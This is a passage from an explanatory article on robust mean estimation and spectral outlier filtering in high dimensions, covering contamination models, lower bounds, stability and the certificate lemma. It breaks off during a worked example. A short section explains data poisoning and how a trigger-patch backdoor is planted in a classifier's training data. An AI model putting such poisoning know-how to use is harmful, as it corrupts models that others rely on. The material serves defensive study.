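# Robust Mean Estimation and Spectral Outlier Filtering in High Dimensions, and Their Use Against Corrupted Training Data

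## What are robust mean estimation and training-data corruption?

Robust mean estimation means estimating the average of a probability distribution from a data set in which a small fraction of the points are wrong, perhaps because an adversary chose them. It belongs to robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, but efficient algorithms for high dimensions have existed only since 2016. Machine learning researchers took up the problem because models train on data that outsiders can tamper with, and because many steps in training or analysing a model amount to averaging long vectors.

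### The task

The data set consists of n points, each a vector of d numbers. Most of the points, called inliers, come from a distribution D with an unknown mean μ. The rest, a fraction ε of the data called the corruption fraction, are outliers, meaning points introduced by corruption, whether or not they look unusual. An algorithm receives all n points, with no indication of which are outliers, and must output an estimate close to μ in Euclidean distance.

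For well-behaved data without corruption, no estimator of the mean has a better error rate than the plain average. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the average's error as a constant times √(d/n) for n points in d dimensions. But a single outlier can ruin the average, because moving one point by a distance t moves the average by t/n, and an adversary can make t arbitrarily large.

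In one dimension, the remedy is the median, the middle value of the sorted data. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, bounds the median's error for Gaussian (bell-curve) inliers at roughly √(2π)·ε standard deviations, given enough samples. With 1% of the data corrupted, the bound is about 0.025 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) observe in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that corruption gives every estimator a minimum error that more data cannot remove. This minimum depends on ε and on the kind of distribution the inliers come from.

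### Variance in a direction

The efficient algorithms use a small amount of linear algebra, which we can illustrate in two dimensions. Suppose we plot a few hundred people as points, with height on the horizontal axis and weight on the vertical, both in suitable units. Tall people tend to weigh more, so the points form an elongated cloud that rises from lower left to upper right. The mean is the point at which the cloud would balance.

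If we move every point by the shortest route onto a straight line through the mean, at any angle, the average squared distance of the moved points from the mean is the variance in that direction. The variance is large when the line runs along the cloud and small when it cuts across it.

The d × d covariance matrix Σ determines the variance of the data in every direction. It is the average of (X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ over the data. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance in the direction of a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. For example, if height and weight each have variance 5 and the entry linking them is 3, the variance is 8 along the rising diagonal and 2 along the falling diagonal. The largest variance in any direction, here 8, is called the top eigenvalue, and the direction where it occurs, here the rising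 diagonal, is the top eigenvector. Checking height and weight separately would miss this larger variance, since each has variance 5.

Nobody can visualize data in a thousand dimensions, but a computer can approximate the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix with little computation. The spectral filter, which Diakonikolas and Kane describe as the method of choice in practice, uses that direction to decide which points to remove.

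### Contamination models

A robustness guarantee holds against a particular kind of adversary, which need not be malicious. Outliers can come from faulty instruments, data-entry errors, or a statistician's assumption that the data are Gaussian when they are only approximately so. An algorithm that handles the worst possible outliers handles these as well.

The oldest model in common use is Huber contamination. Each sample comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution E with probability ε. The adversary can choose any E but must choose it before any samples are drawn. It can add bad points but cannot remove good ones.

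Total-variation contamination removes the second restriction. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The adversary replaces D with any distribution within distance ε of it, and the algorithm receives independent samples from the replacement. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Diakonikolas and Kane, illustrates this with a bell curve that has lost its right tail and gained a bump further out. Every Huber mixture lies within distance ε of D, so this adversary can do anything that Huber's can.

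In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects all n samples drawn from a distribution D, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. In the version given in *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), which is based on a lecture by Sam Hopkins at MIT, the adversary also knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power. Learning theorists call the same model "nasty noise".

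The strong adversary can imitate the total-variation adversary. If two distributions are within total-variation distance ε, each sample from the first can be paired with a sample from the second so that the two differ with probability at most ε. The strong adversary looks at its n samples and replaces those that differ from their partners. It needs a budget slightly larger than εn, because the number of differing pairs may exceed εn by chance. The total-variation adversary cannot in general imitate the strong one, because it commits in advance and cannot adapt to the particular sample drawn. Adaptive tampering also complicates proofs. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that even the samples the adversary left alone may no longer be independent of one another.

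Until recently, it was not known how much an adversary gains by seeing the data before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a larger sample can always make up for this advantage. They collect more data than the original algorithm needs and run the algorithm on a random subsample. The adversary has to place its outliers without knowing which points will be chosen, so it loses most of its ability to coordinate them. This can take considerably more data, since their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. Some increase is unavoidable in general. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), studied hypothesis tests about a Gaussian's mean and found settings where n samples suffice against an adversary that commits in advance, but about n^(4/3) are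 needed against an adaptive one. The gap depends on the task. For deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that the two kinds of adversary require comparable sample sizes once ε is adjusted slightly.

Most efficient algorithms for mean estimation work in the strong model, and authors usually state their results for it because those results also hold in the weaker models. All three models require ε to be below one half, because an adversary who controls half of the data can make the data an even mixture of two distributions with distant means, and no algorithm could identify which half was genuine.

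### Why the inliers need assumptions

Limiting the adversary is not enough, because for some distributions, deleting a few points removes the information needed to estimate the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example on the number line. For each number x, let D_x be a distribution that has mean x, takes the exact value x with probability ε, and gives no other single value a positive probability. On clean data, one can find the mean by sampling until some value appears twice, since that value is x. An adversary with corruption fraction ε can move every copy of x elsewhere. The remaining points may carry no information about x, because without a limit on the tails, values too rare to appear in the sample can determine the mean.

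For a cruder example, suppose that the inliers equal 0 with probability 99% and some large number M with probability 1%, so their mean is M/100. An adversary who can change 1% of the data changes every M to 0. The data set is now all zeros, as it would be if the inliers were always 0, so M cannot be recovered from it, however large M is.

Assumptions about the inliers limit this kind of attack. If the variance of the inliers is at most 1, then M can be no larger than about 10, and the means under the two explanations of the all-zero data set differ by only 0.1. Bahng and Zhang use essentially this argument to show that a bound on the variance leaves an unavoidable error of order √ε. For Gaussian inliers, which have much thinner tails, the unavoidable error is of order ε. If every inlier had the same value, a majority vote would recover the mean exactly, but few real data sets are like that.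 Theorists therefore look for assumptions weak enough to be believable and strong enough to be useful. The usual assumption in high dimensions is that the top eigenvalue of the inliers' covariance matrix is at most some σ², which means that their variance in every direction is at most σ².

Kamath notes that not knowing ε usually matters little, but the textbook chapter gives an exception. If an algorithm assumes only bounded variance and is given neither ε nor the variance bound σ², it cannot guarantee the √ε rate with any amount of data.

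### Corrupted training data

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data to change the behaviour of the model that learns from it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on a model's availability, which make it perform badly in general, from attacks on its integrity, which make it produce particular wrong outputs. They list poisoning under both. Bahng and Zhang treat strong contamination as a natural model of the threat, in which the attacker reads the training set and inserts malicious points. Strong contamination also lets the attacker delete points, which is more power than many real attackers have. Someone who plants web pages for a company to collect can add data but can seldom delete anyone else's.

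A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the standard example, an image classifier labels photographs correctly unless a small coloured patch is in one corner, in which case it gives the label that the attacker picked. The attacker causes this by adding training images that have both the patch and the wrong label. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor, because the test images have no patch. The poisoned examples can be a small share of the data set, which is the setting that robust statistics studies.

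The geometry described above works poorly on raw images and text, since two photographs of the same dog may differ in almost every pixel. A neural network turns each input into a series of intermediate vectors, one per layer, whose entries are the activations (outputs) of that layer's artificial neurons. The vector that a trained network produces at a chosen layer is called the input's learned representation, or embedding. In the late layers of a well-trained network, inputs with similar content tend to have similar representations. Poisoned examples may then be separated from clean ones along some direction, which the spectral signatures defence tries to find.

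Training a model involves averaging over examples. In gradient descent, the computer calculates a gradient for each training example, a vector that describes how a small change in the model's parameters would alter the error on that example, and adjusts the parameters according to the average gradient. Poisoned examples contribute their own gradients to this average, so every training step contains a mean estimation problem with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. The University of Washington's *Robust optimization* (2025), a later lecture in the same course, uses robust mean estimators almost as black boxes to build robust methods for regression and classification. Researchers also average representations. The mean representation of all the images with one label serves as the centre of that class, and a new image can take the label of the nearest centre. To find a direction in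 activation space that corresponds to a concept, researchers often subtract the mean activation on one set of inputs from the mean on another, and outliers in either set shift that direction.

### History up to 2016

For much of the twentieth century, the standard advice was to choose the parameters that make the observed data most likely, a principle Ronald Fisher formulated in 1922. For the mean of a Gaussian, this gives the plain average. In 1960 John Tukey showed that when the data are only nearly Gaussian, estimators that had fallen out of favour do better than Fisher's. Peter Huber introduced his contamination model in 1964. Much of the early theory concerned an estimator's breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted data at which its error can become arbitrarily large. The plain average has a breakdown point of zero, and the median reaches the maximum of one half.

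The median is hard to extend to many dimensions. Tukey proposed one version in 1975. Each flat cut through a candidate point divides the data in two, and the point's depth is the smallest number of data points on either side of any such cut. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. For Gaussian inliers and enough samples, its error is of order ε in any dimension, which is the best possible. But computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no moderate-sized data set with more than six dimensions for which anyone had computed it. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but the error can grow like ε√d. The breakdown point doesn't reflect this growth. It is one half for the coordinate-wise median in every dimension, higher than the Tukey median's one third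 on Gaussian data under Huber contamination.

Huber was pessimistic because the effort of computing the good estimators rose exponentially with the dimension d. He wrote that "they break down by failing to give a timely answer", and expected that heuristics and judgement would have to replace theorems. In a 1997 retrospective he asked for methods that could handle a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns, and thought this requirement ruled out all the recent proposals. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 still either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew polynomially with it.

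That year, two groups independently found efficient estimators whose error grows little or not at all with the dimension. Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart gave the first whose error does not depend on the dimension (journal version, *Robust Estimators in High-Dimensions Without the Computational Intractability*, 2019). For Gaussian inliers with variance 1 in every direction, their mean estimator has error of order ε√log(1/ε), apart from the usual sampling error. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gave a slightly weaker bound, of order ε√log d, with a method that also covers many non-Gaussian distributions. Lai, Rao and Vempala's program handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop. Both groups had earlier work to draw on, since spectral techniques for removing outliers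 had already appeared in work on learning classifiers from noisy data.

Ignoring constants, with 10,000 dimensions and 1% corruption, the error is about 100ε in the worst case for the coordinate-wise median, an older fast method, about 3ε for Lai and colleagues' estimator, and about 2ε for the dimension-free estimator.

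## Why can a few corrupted points move a high-dimensional average so far?

In one dimension, the most damaging outliers are easy to spot. If the inliers are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, hardly any lie more than four units from the mean, so an analyst can discard every point beyond that distance. If 1% of the points are corrupted, the remaining outliers can then move the average by at most about 0.04. In 10,000 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, a typical inlier lies about 100 units from the mean. The analyst has to keep points at that distance, so outliers there can still move the average by about 1.

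### The shell at distance √d

If the inliers are Gaussian with identity covariance, their coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. The squared distance from an inlier to the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, one per coordinate. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages d, and the distance is about √d.

With so many terms, the random fluctuations largely cancel. The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d), and the University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) shows that the probability of it differing from d by more than t√d falls exponentially as t grows. For d = 10,000, the squared distance is 10,000 give or take 141, so the distance is 100 give or take 0.7. Almost all the inliers lie in a thin shell between 98 and 102 units from the mean, and practically none lie near the mean.

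Along any one direction fixed in advance, however, an inlier typically deviates by only about 1. Its distance of 100 comes from 10,000 small deviations that vary from point to point. An adversary can instead put the whole distance into one direction. The point μ + 100v, where v is a unit vector, is extreme along v, but a test that checks only distance from the mean would not reject it, because it is no farther away than a typical inlier.

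### A shift of ε√d

Suppose that the adversary replaces a fraction ε of the data with copies of μ + √d·v. Apart from sampling error, the average becomes

(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + √d·v) = μ + ε√d·v,

so it is off by ε√d. With d = 10,000, the shift is 1 when ε is 1% and 10 when ε is 10%. The sampling error √(d/n) for a million clean points is only 0.1. With 1% corruption, then, the average of a million points is about as inaccurate as the average of 10,000 clean ones. With 10% corruption, 100 clean points would do as well.

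A shift of 1 matters even when the typical distance is 100, because the inliers have a standard deviation of only 1 along the direction of the shift. Two such Gaussians whose means are 1 apart have a total variation distance of about 0.38. With 10% corruption the means are 10 apart, and a Gaussian fitted to the data would barely overlap with the true one.

The damage depends on the outliers lying in the same direction from the true mean. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the second chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, compares this attack with one that scatters outliers around the shell in random directions. Those outliers may be impossible to tell from inliers, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. In the example with a million points and 1% corruption, they would move the average by about 0.01, well below the sampling error. An estimator can therefore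 leave them in the data and deal only with outliers that shift the average in the same direction, which the chapter calls a "conspiracy".

### Three remedies that fail

The obvious precaution is pruning, and the textbook chapter describes a version that deletes every point further than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median. This removes hardly any inliers and bounds an otherwise unbounded error, but it does not remove outliers in the shell. Tightening the threshold does not help much, even if μ is known exactly. A threshold noticeably below √d deletes nearly all the inliers, and one just above √d still lets outliers shift the mean by ε√d. Pruning therefore works only if ε shrinks as the dimension grows. To keep the shift down to 0.1, the corruption fraction must be at most 0.1% in 10,000 dimensions and 0.01% in a million.

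The coordinate-wise median ignores distance, and a different choice of v makes it fail. Suppose every outlier exceeds the mean by exactly 1 in each of the 10,000 coordinates. Each outlier then lies at distance 100, in the shell, and no single coordinate looks odd, since a deviation of one standard deviation is routine. But the outliers are all on the same side of the mean in every coordinate, so the median moves to the value b at which the inliers below it make up half of the whole data set. This gives (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below b. For ε = 1%, b is about 0.0127. That error is small in one coordinate, but across 10,000 coordinates the errors combine to a distance of √10,000 × 0.0127, or about 1.3. At 10% corruption the distance is about 14. In this example the median does slightly worse than the plain average, which is off by 1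 at 1% corruption and by 10 at 10%.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. One can picture every data point pulling the estimate towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, so that a single remote outlier has little influence. But if all the outliers lie in direction v, they pull together with a total force of ε. The inliers resist only weakly. Once the estimate has moved a distance t along v, a typical inlier is still about √d away in a nearly perpendicular direction, and only a fraction t/√(t² + d) of its pull acts against the movement. The forces balance when

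(1 − ε) · t/√(t² + d) = ε,

which for small ε gives t ≈ ε√d. In the running example, t is about 1 at 1% corruption and 11 at 10%. Lai and colleagues prove that the error is of this order even with unlimited data, using inliers that have no variance at all along v.

Because of such failures, the University of Washington lecture recommends estimators that work with projections of the data onto a few dimensions at a time, since statistics based on the length of a vector are too noisy in high dimensions. The coordinate-wise median does use projections, but only onto the d coordinate axes, and the adversary can choose a direction between those axes.

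### Checking every direction

The Tukey median takes every direction into account, because a point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. With Gaussian inliers and plenty of data, an adversary cannot move this median far.

When ε = 1%, the true mean has a depth of at least 49%, because any cut through it has half of the inliers on each side and the adversary can remove at most 1% of the data from one side. For a candidate 0.075 units from the mean, a cut through the candidate perpendicular to the line joining them has about 47% of the inliers beyond it. Outliers can raise this to at most 48%, so the candidate cannot be the deepest point. This limit is even lower for candidates further away, so the Tukey median must lie within 0.075 of the mean. The same argument gives a radius of 0.84 when ε = 10%.

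The dimension enters this argument only through the amount of data needed, because the share of the sample beyond a cut has to be close to its expected value for all cuts at once. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) gave what they believe was the first error bound for the Tukey median under Huber contamination, forty years after Tukey proposed it. The squared error is of the order of d/n or ε², whichever is larger. For the coordinate-wise median, they show that the worst-case squared error is of the order of d times the larger of 1/n and ε². Ignoring constants, with a million points in 10,000 dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can tolerate about √n = 1,000 outliers before its error exceeds the usual sampling rate, and the Tukey median can tolerate about √(dn) = 100,000.

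For clean data, *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) refines the sampling part by replacing d with the effective rank, which is the total variance over all coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. The effective rank is much smaller than d if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

The obstacle is computation. The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute, and *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* (2006) proves hardness for nine other robust estimators, including several commonly used for regression and covariance. It also presents a data set on which a standard R routine has a probability below 0.0001 of finding the right answer.

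These results concern particular estimators on worst-case inputs. They leave open whether some other estimator could reach similar accuracy quickly on data that are mostly Gaussian.

A more direct way to use every direction is to solve many one-dimensional problems. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes such an estimator for Gaussian inliers:

1. Choose a net, a finite set of unit vectors spread so densely that every direction has a member of the set nearby.
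2. For each v in the net, project the data onto v and take the median m_v, which is within order ε of the true mean's projection v·μ.
3. Find any point μ̂ whose projection is within order ε of m_v for every v in the net.

Such a point exists because μ qualifies. For any point μ̂ that passes, the projections of μ̂ and μ onto each v in the net are both within order ε of m_v, so they are within order ε of each other. The net contains a vector close to the direction from μ to μ̂, and the projections onto that vector differ by nearly the full distance between the two points. The error is therefore of order ε in any dimension.

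The estimator needs on the order of d/ε² samples, which is 100 million in the running example with 1% corruption. That is a lot of data, but the estimator is impractical mainly because the size of the net must grow exponentially with d. If the net held 2^d vectors, the estimator would have to compute about 10^15 medians in 50 dimensions, and in 10,000 dimensions the number of medians would have more than 3,000 digits. Step 3 then requires solving a linear program with at least one constraint for each vector.

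The same construction works for asymmetric inliers, whose median may differ from their mean. Diakonikolas and Kane replace the median in step 2 with a trimmed mean, which discards a few of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The error is then larger than order ε, which no estimator can avoid.

### Limits that no estimator can beat

The limits come from comparing two distributions, X and Y, that the inliers could plausibly follow. Suppose their means differ and their total variation distance is at most 2ε. Their even mixture Z is then within ε of both. Whether the inliers follow X or Y, the adversary can alter the data to look like samples from Z. The algorithm therefore has no information about which mean is correct, and its estimate is off by at least half the distance between the two means in one of the cases.

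The same argument works for a Huber adversary, which can only add points, except that X and Y must be a little closer together, within ε/(1 − ε). To find the limit for a class of inliers, one looks for the two distributions in the class that are this close and have means as far apart as possible.

For Gaussians with variance 1, the University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) shows that two distributions whose means are a small distance δ apart have a total variation distance of about δ/√(2π). Setting this equal to 2ε puts the means about 5ε apart, so the unavoidable error is half that distance, about 2.5ε, or 0.025 at 1% corruption. The median achieves this in one dimension. Under Huber contamination the limit is half as large, √(π/2)·ε, and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes that the median achieves this too. In higher dimensions the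 adversary can place the two means along any line, so a limit of order ε still applies. The Tukey median and the net estimator show that this limit does not grow with d.

If the inliers need not be exactly Gaussian, the adversary can hide a change in the tails. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) compares a standard Gaussian with a copy in which a fraction ε of the probability is placed at a single point, √log(1/ε) from the centre. At ε = 1% this point is 2.1 standard deviations out, where a Gaussian already has some probability, so the altered distribution is still sub-Gaussian. Its mean has moved by ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.021.

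The added clump also raises the variance slightly. If one distribution has its clump on the right and the other on the left, their variances match, and dividing both by their common standard deviation makes the variance exactly 1. The limit for sub-Gaussian inliers with identity covariance is therefore of order ε√log(1/ε). The limit for Gaussians is smaller because an estimator that relies on the bell shape can find the mean from the middle of the data and ignore the tails. In the wider sub-Gaussian class, the tails may shift the true mean, so an estimator cannot safely ignore them.

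If the variance in every direction is only known to be at most 1, a fraction ε of the inliers can lie as far out as 1/√ε, as in the earlier example of the all-zero data set, and the means then differ by √ε. Bahng and Zhang show that, up to a constant factor, this is the largest possible gap between the means of two distributions that are within total variation distance ε and each have variance at most 1.

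Assumptions of intermediate strength give intermediate limits. For example, if the fourth power of the deviation from the mean has a bounded average, the limit is of order ε^(3/4). In each of these wider classes, the limit is ε multiplied by the distance at which the class allows a fraction ε of the inliers to lie. Ignoring constants, the limits are:

| Assumption about the inliers | Order of the unavoidable error | At ε = 1% | At ε = 10% |
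|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | ε | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

More data cannot reduce these errors. Even with an unlimited sample, an algorithm could learn the mixture Z perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it came from X or from Y. More data reduces only the sampling error, which is added to these errors. For Gaussian inliers under Huber contamination, Chen and colleagues prove that every estimator's squared error is at least of the order of d/n or ε², whichever is larger. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) also divides the error into sampling and contamination parts, for corruption fractions close to one half. In 10,000 dimensions with 1% corruption, the sampling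 error falls to 0.025 at about 16 million points, and collecting more helps little.

With unlimited data and computing time, the best possible error guarantee for this example is between 0.025 and the Tukey median's 0.075. The three fast remedies are all off by 1 or more. The outliers that cause this larger error also raise the variance along v from 1 to about 100, so an algorithm can find v from the covariance matrix without searching a net.

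## How does the covariance reveal the outliers that matter?

Outliers can shift the average only if most of their weight lies on one side of the true mean. Points far out on one side raise the variance in that direction, and a larger shift requires a larger increase.

Suppose that a fraction ε of the points shifts the average by δ in direction v. Because these points are such a small part of the data, they must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average, measured along v. The average of their squared deviations is at least the square of their average deviation, (δ/ε)². Multiplying by their share of the data, they contribute at least

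ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along v. With 1% corruption, a shift of 1 adds at least 100 to a variance that is otherwise about 1. A shift of 0.1 adds at least 1, and a shift of 0.01 adds only 0.01. An adversary with fewer points must put them further out, which makes the same shift easier to see. At 0.1% corruption, a shift of 0.1 adds at least 10.

Outliers scattered around the shell in random directions barely change the average or the variance. Each has a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean, but spread over 10,000 dimensions this comes to about 1 in a typical direction, the same as for an inlier. Diakonikolas and Kane call the outliers that can change the estimate significantly "consequential outliers." Whether a point is consequential depends on the other outliers. Among a million points, one at μ + 100v moves the average by 0.0001, while 10,000 copies of it move the average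 by 1.

A limit on the covariance's top eigenvalue limits the variance in every direction at once. Kamath suggests that this property, which the Tukey median shares, is important for keeping the error from growing with the dimension.

The argument so far has a gap, because the adversary can delete inliers as well as add outliers. Suppose the inliers are Gaussian and the adversary deletes the 1% furthest out along v, on both sides. The variance of the remaining inliers along v falls from 1 to about 0.92. The adversary can then put its outliers 2.9 units from the mean, all on one side, which brings the variance back to its clean value of 1 and shifts the average by 0.029. Ruling out larger shifts of this kind requires a limit on how far deletions can lower the variance.

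### Stability

The usual condition on the inliers is stability, which *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* defines as follows. Let ε be below one half and δ at least ε. A finite set S is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ if, for every unit vector v and every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

1. the average of v·(x − μ) over the subset is between −δ and δ;
2. the average of (v·(x − μ))² over the subset is within δ²/ε of 1.

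In other words, deleting any ε fraction of the inliers leaves their mean within δ of μ and their variance close to 1 in every direction. The expression δ²/ε appears again because deleting points reverses the effect of adding them. Deleting a fraction ε of the points, at an average deviation of δ/ε, moves the mean by about δ and removes at least δ²/ε of the variance. The definition assumes that the inliers have variance 1 in every direction. If they have a different known covariance matrix Σ, multiplying the data by Σ^(−1/2) reduces the problem to this case.

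For Gaussian inliers and ε = 1%, the deletion that shifts the mean the most removes the top 1% of points along some direction, and it shifts the mean by 0.027. Deleting the most extreme 1% in total, split between the two tails, lowers the variance by about 0.075. Setting δ²/ε equal to 0.075 also gives δ ≈ 0.027, so with unlimited data, Gaussian inliers are stable with δ of about 0.027. In general, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε), because the most extreme ε fraction of a Gaussian lies about √log(1/ε) from the mean.

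Stability is a property of a particular set of points and involves no probability, so the analysis of an algorithm can be split into two parts. The first shows that a clean sample is very likely to be stable, and the second shows that the algorithm succeeds on any corruption of a stable set. Adaptive tampering can make the surviving inliers depend on one another, but the analysis still holds because the stability conditions cover every large subset, including the one the adversary leaves.

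Researchers use several names for similar conditions. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) mentions "good" sets and "resilience", which restricts only the means of the subsets.

### How many samples are needed

It is not obvious that a random sample would satisfy a condition on so many subsets. For Gaussian inliers, the University of Washington's *Lecture 6* (2025) proves a version of stability by counting them. There are at most about exp(2εn log(1/ε)) ways to choose εn points out of n. For any one choice, the probability that the chosen points have a mean further than t from μ is at most of order exp(Ad − cεnt²), where A and c are constants. Multiplying these gives a bound on the probability that any choice at all has such a mean, and the bound becomes tiny once t exceeds the order of

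√log(1/ε) + √(d/(εn)).

Deleting εn points therefore moves the mean by at most about ε times this distance. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, because the number of subsets also grows with n.

The mean of the full sample must also be close to μ. Its sampling error √(d/n) falls to ε√log(1/ε) when n is of order d/(ε² log(1/ε)), which is the sample size in the lecture. Ignoring constants, this is 22 million points for 10,000 dimensions and 1% corruption. For sub-Gaussian inliers, Diakonikolas and Kane give d/ε², or 100 million. A smaller sample can still be stable, but with a larger δ. With a million points, the sampling error alone makes δ at least about 0.1.

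If the inliers are only known to have variance at most 1 in every direction, the required number of samples is smaller, of order d/ε apart from logarithmic factors, which is a million in the same example. But δ is then of order √ε, or 0.1, and the sample as a whole may not be stable. Suppose each inlier has a 1/n chance of lying √(dn) from the mean in a random direction, and otherwise lies exactly at the mean. The variance of this distribution is 1 in every direction. A sample of n points has a 63% chance of including at least one distant point, and a single one raises the sample's variance in its direction to about d, which is 10,000 here. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) handles this by counting a fraction ε of the inliers as outliers, which roughly doubles the corruption fraction. The remaining inliers are stable with high probability.

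Most early proofs established stability only with a fixed probability such as 99%. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, showed that the probability that a large subset of the inliers fails to be stable can be exponentially small. Reducing this failure probability to τ adds a term of order √(log(1/τ)/n) to δ. With a million points and a failure probability of one in a billion, this term is about 0.005. Their bound had an extra logarithmic factor in the part that depends on the dimension. Oliveira and colleagues removed that factor with one proof that covers every assumption from bounded variance to bounds on arbitrarily high moments.

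In *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, Iakovidis and Pensia (2026) found that earlier work had misapplied a standard inequality in such a proof for sub-Gaussian inliers whose mean has few non-zero coordinates. They supplied a valid proof.

### The certificate lemma

Stability makes it possible to judge the average of a corrupted data set from its top eigenvalue. Let S be an (ε, δ)-stable set with ε at most 1/3, and let T be the data set after an adversary has replaced up to a fraction ε of S. The certificate lemma states that if the top eigenvalue of T's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, for some λ ≥ 0, then the average of T is within order

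δ + √(ελ)

of μ. According to *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, every known algorithm for robust mean estimation relies on this lemma or a variant of it.

The proof, which follows Diakonikolas and Kane with the constants filled in, divides T into the surviving inliers, a fraction 1 − ε, and the outliers, a fraction ε. (If the adversary replaced fewer points than it could have, we can count some untouched inliers among the outliers.) Write μ_in and Σ_in for the mean and covariance matrix of the surviving inliers, and μ_out and Σ_out for those of the outliers. Then

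Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)(μ_in − μ_out)(μ_in − μ_out)ᵀ.

This is the standard division of variance into variation within and between groups. The first two terms are the spread of each group around its own mean, weighted by the group's size. The last term comes from the difference between the groups' means. If every point sat at its group's mean, this term would be the whole covariance matrix.

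Now let v be the direction from μ_in to μ_out, and let g be the distance between them. Each term can be bounded along v:

- The total is at most 1 + λ, since no direction has more variance than the top eigenvalue.
- The variance of the surviving inliers is at least 1 − 2δ²/ε. Stability guarantees 1 − δ²/ε when deviations are measured from μ, and measuring them from μ_in instead lowers this by at most δ², which is less than δ²/ε.
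- The variance of the outliers around their own mean cannot be negative, so the proof simply drops this term.
- The gap between the means contributes ε(1 − ε)g².

Together these give

1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − 2δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)g².

Moving the inlier term to the left shows that ε(1 − ε)g² is at most λ + ε + 2δ²/ε. Since δ is at least ε, the lone ε is no larger than δ²/ε, so the right-hand side is at most λ + 3δ²/ε. Dividing by ε(1 − ε), where 1 − ε is at least 2/3, and taking square roots gives

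g ≤ 1.3√(λ/ε) + 2.2δ/ε.

The outliers' mean may still be far from the inliers' mean, but the outliers have only a fraction ε of the weight. The average of T is μ_in + ε(μ_out − μ_in), so it lies at a distance εg from μ_in, and μ_in is within δ of μ by stability. The error is therefore at most

δ + εg ≤ 3.2δ + 1.3√(ελ),

which proves the lemma.

The √(ελ) term in the bound comes from the relation between shift and variance. If outliers add at most λ to the variance, they can shift the average by up to about √(ελ). The δ term covers sampling error and the error caused by deleting inliers to make room for outliers. Once λ falls to about δ²/ε, the two terms are roughly equal, and lowering the top eigenvalue further hardly improves the guarantee.

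The proof uses only the lower limit on the inliers' variance. The upper limit matters when an algorithm decides which points to remove, because it ensures that the inliers cannot cause a large excess in variance.

If the inliers' covariance matrix is unknown, a weaker version of the lemma still holds. In *Lecture 4*, the University of Washington course assumes only that the clean sample has variance at most C in every direction. The corrupted average is then within

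(√(2Cε) + √(ε × top eigenvalue)) / (1 − ε)

of the clean sample's average. This cannot certify an error much below √ε, because the formula contains the whole top eigenvalue and not just its excess over 1. Gaussian data with known covariance allow a better bound because one can subtract the variance that the inliers should have.

### A worked example

Suppose we have a million points in 10,000 dimensions, with Gaussian inliers of variance 1 and 1% corruption. We first need to know what the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance would be without outliers. It would be above 1, because some directions have a higher variance in the sample by chance, and the top eigenvalue is the highest of these variances. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) gives its limiting value for large samples as (1 + √(d/n))², which is about 1.21 here.

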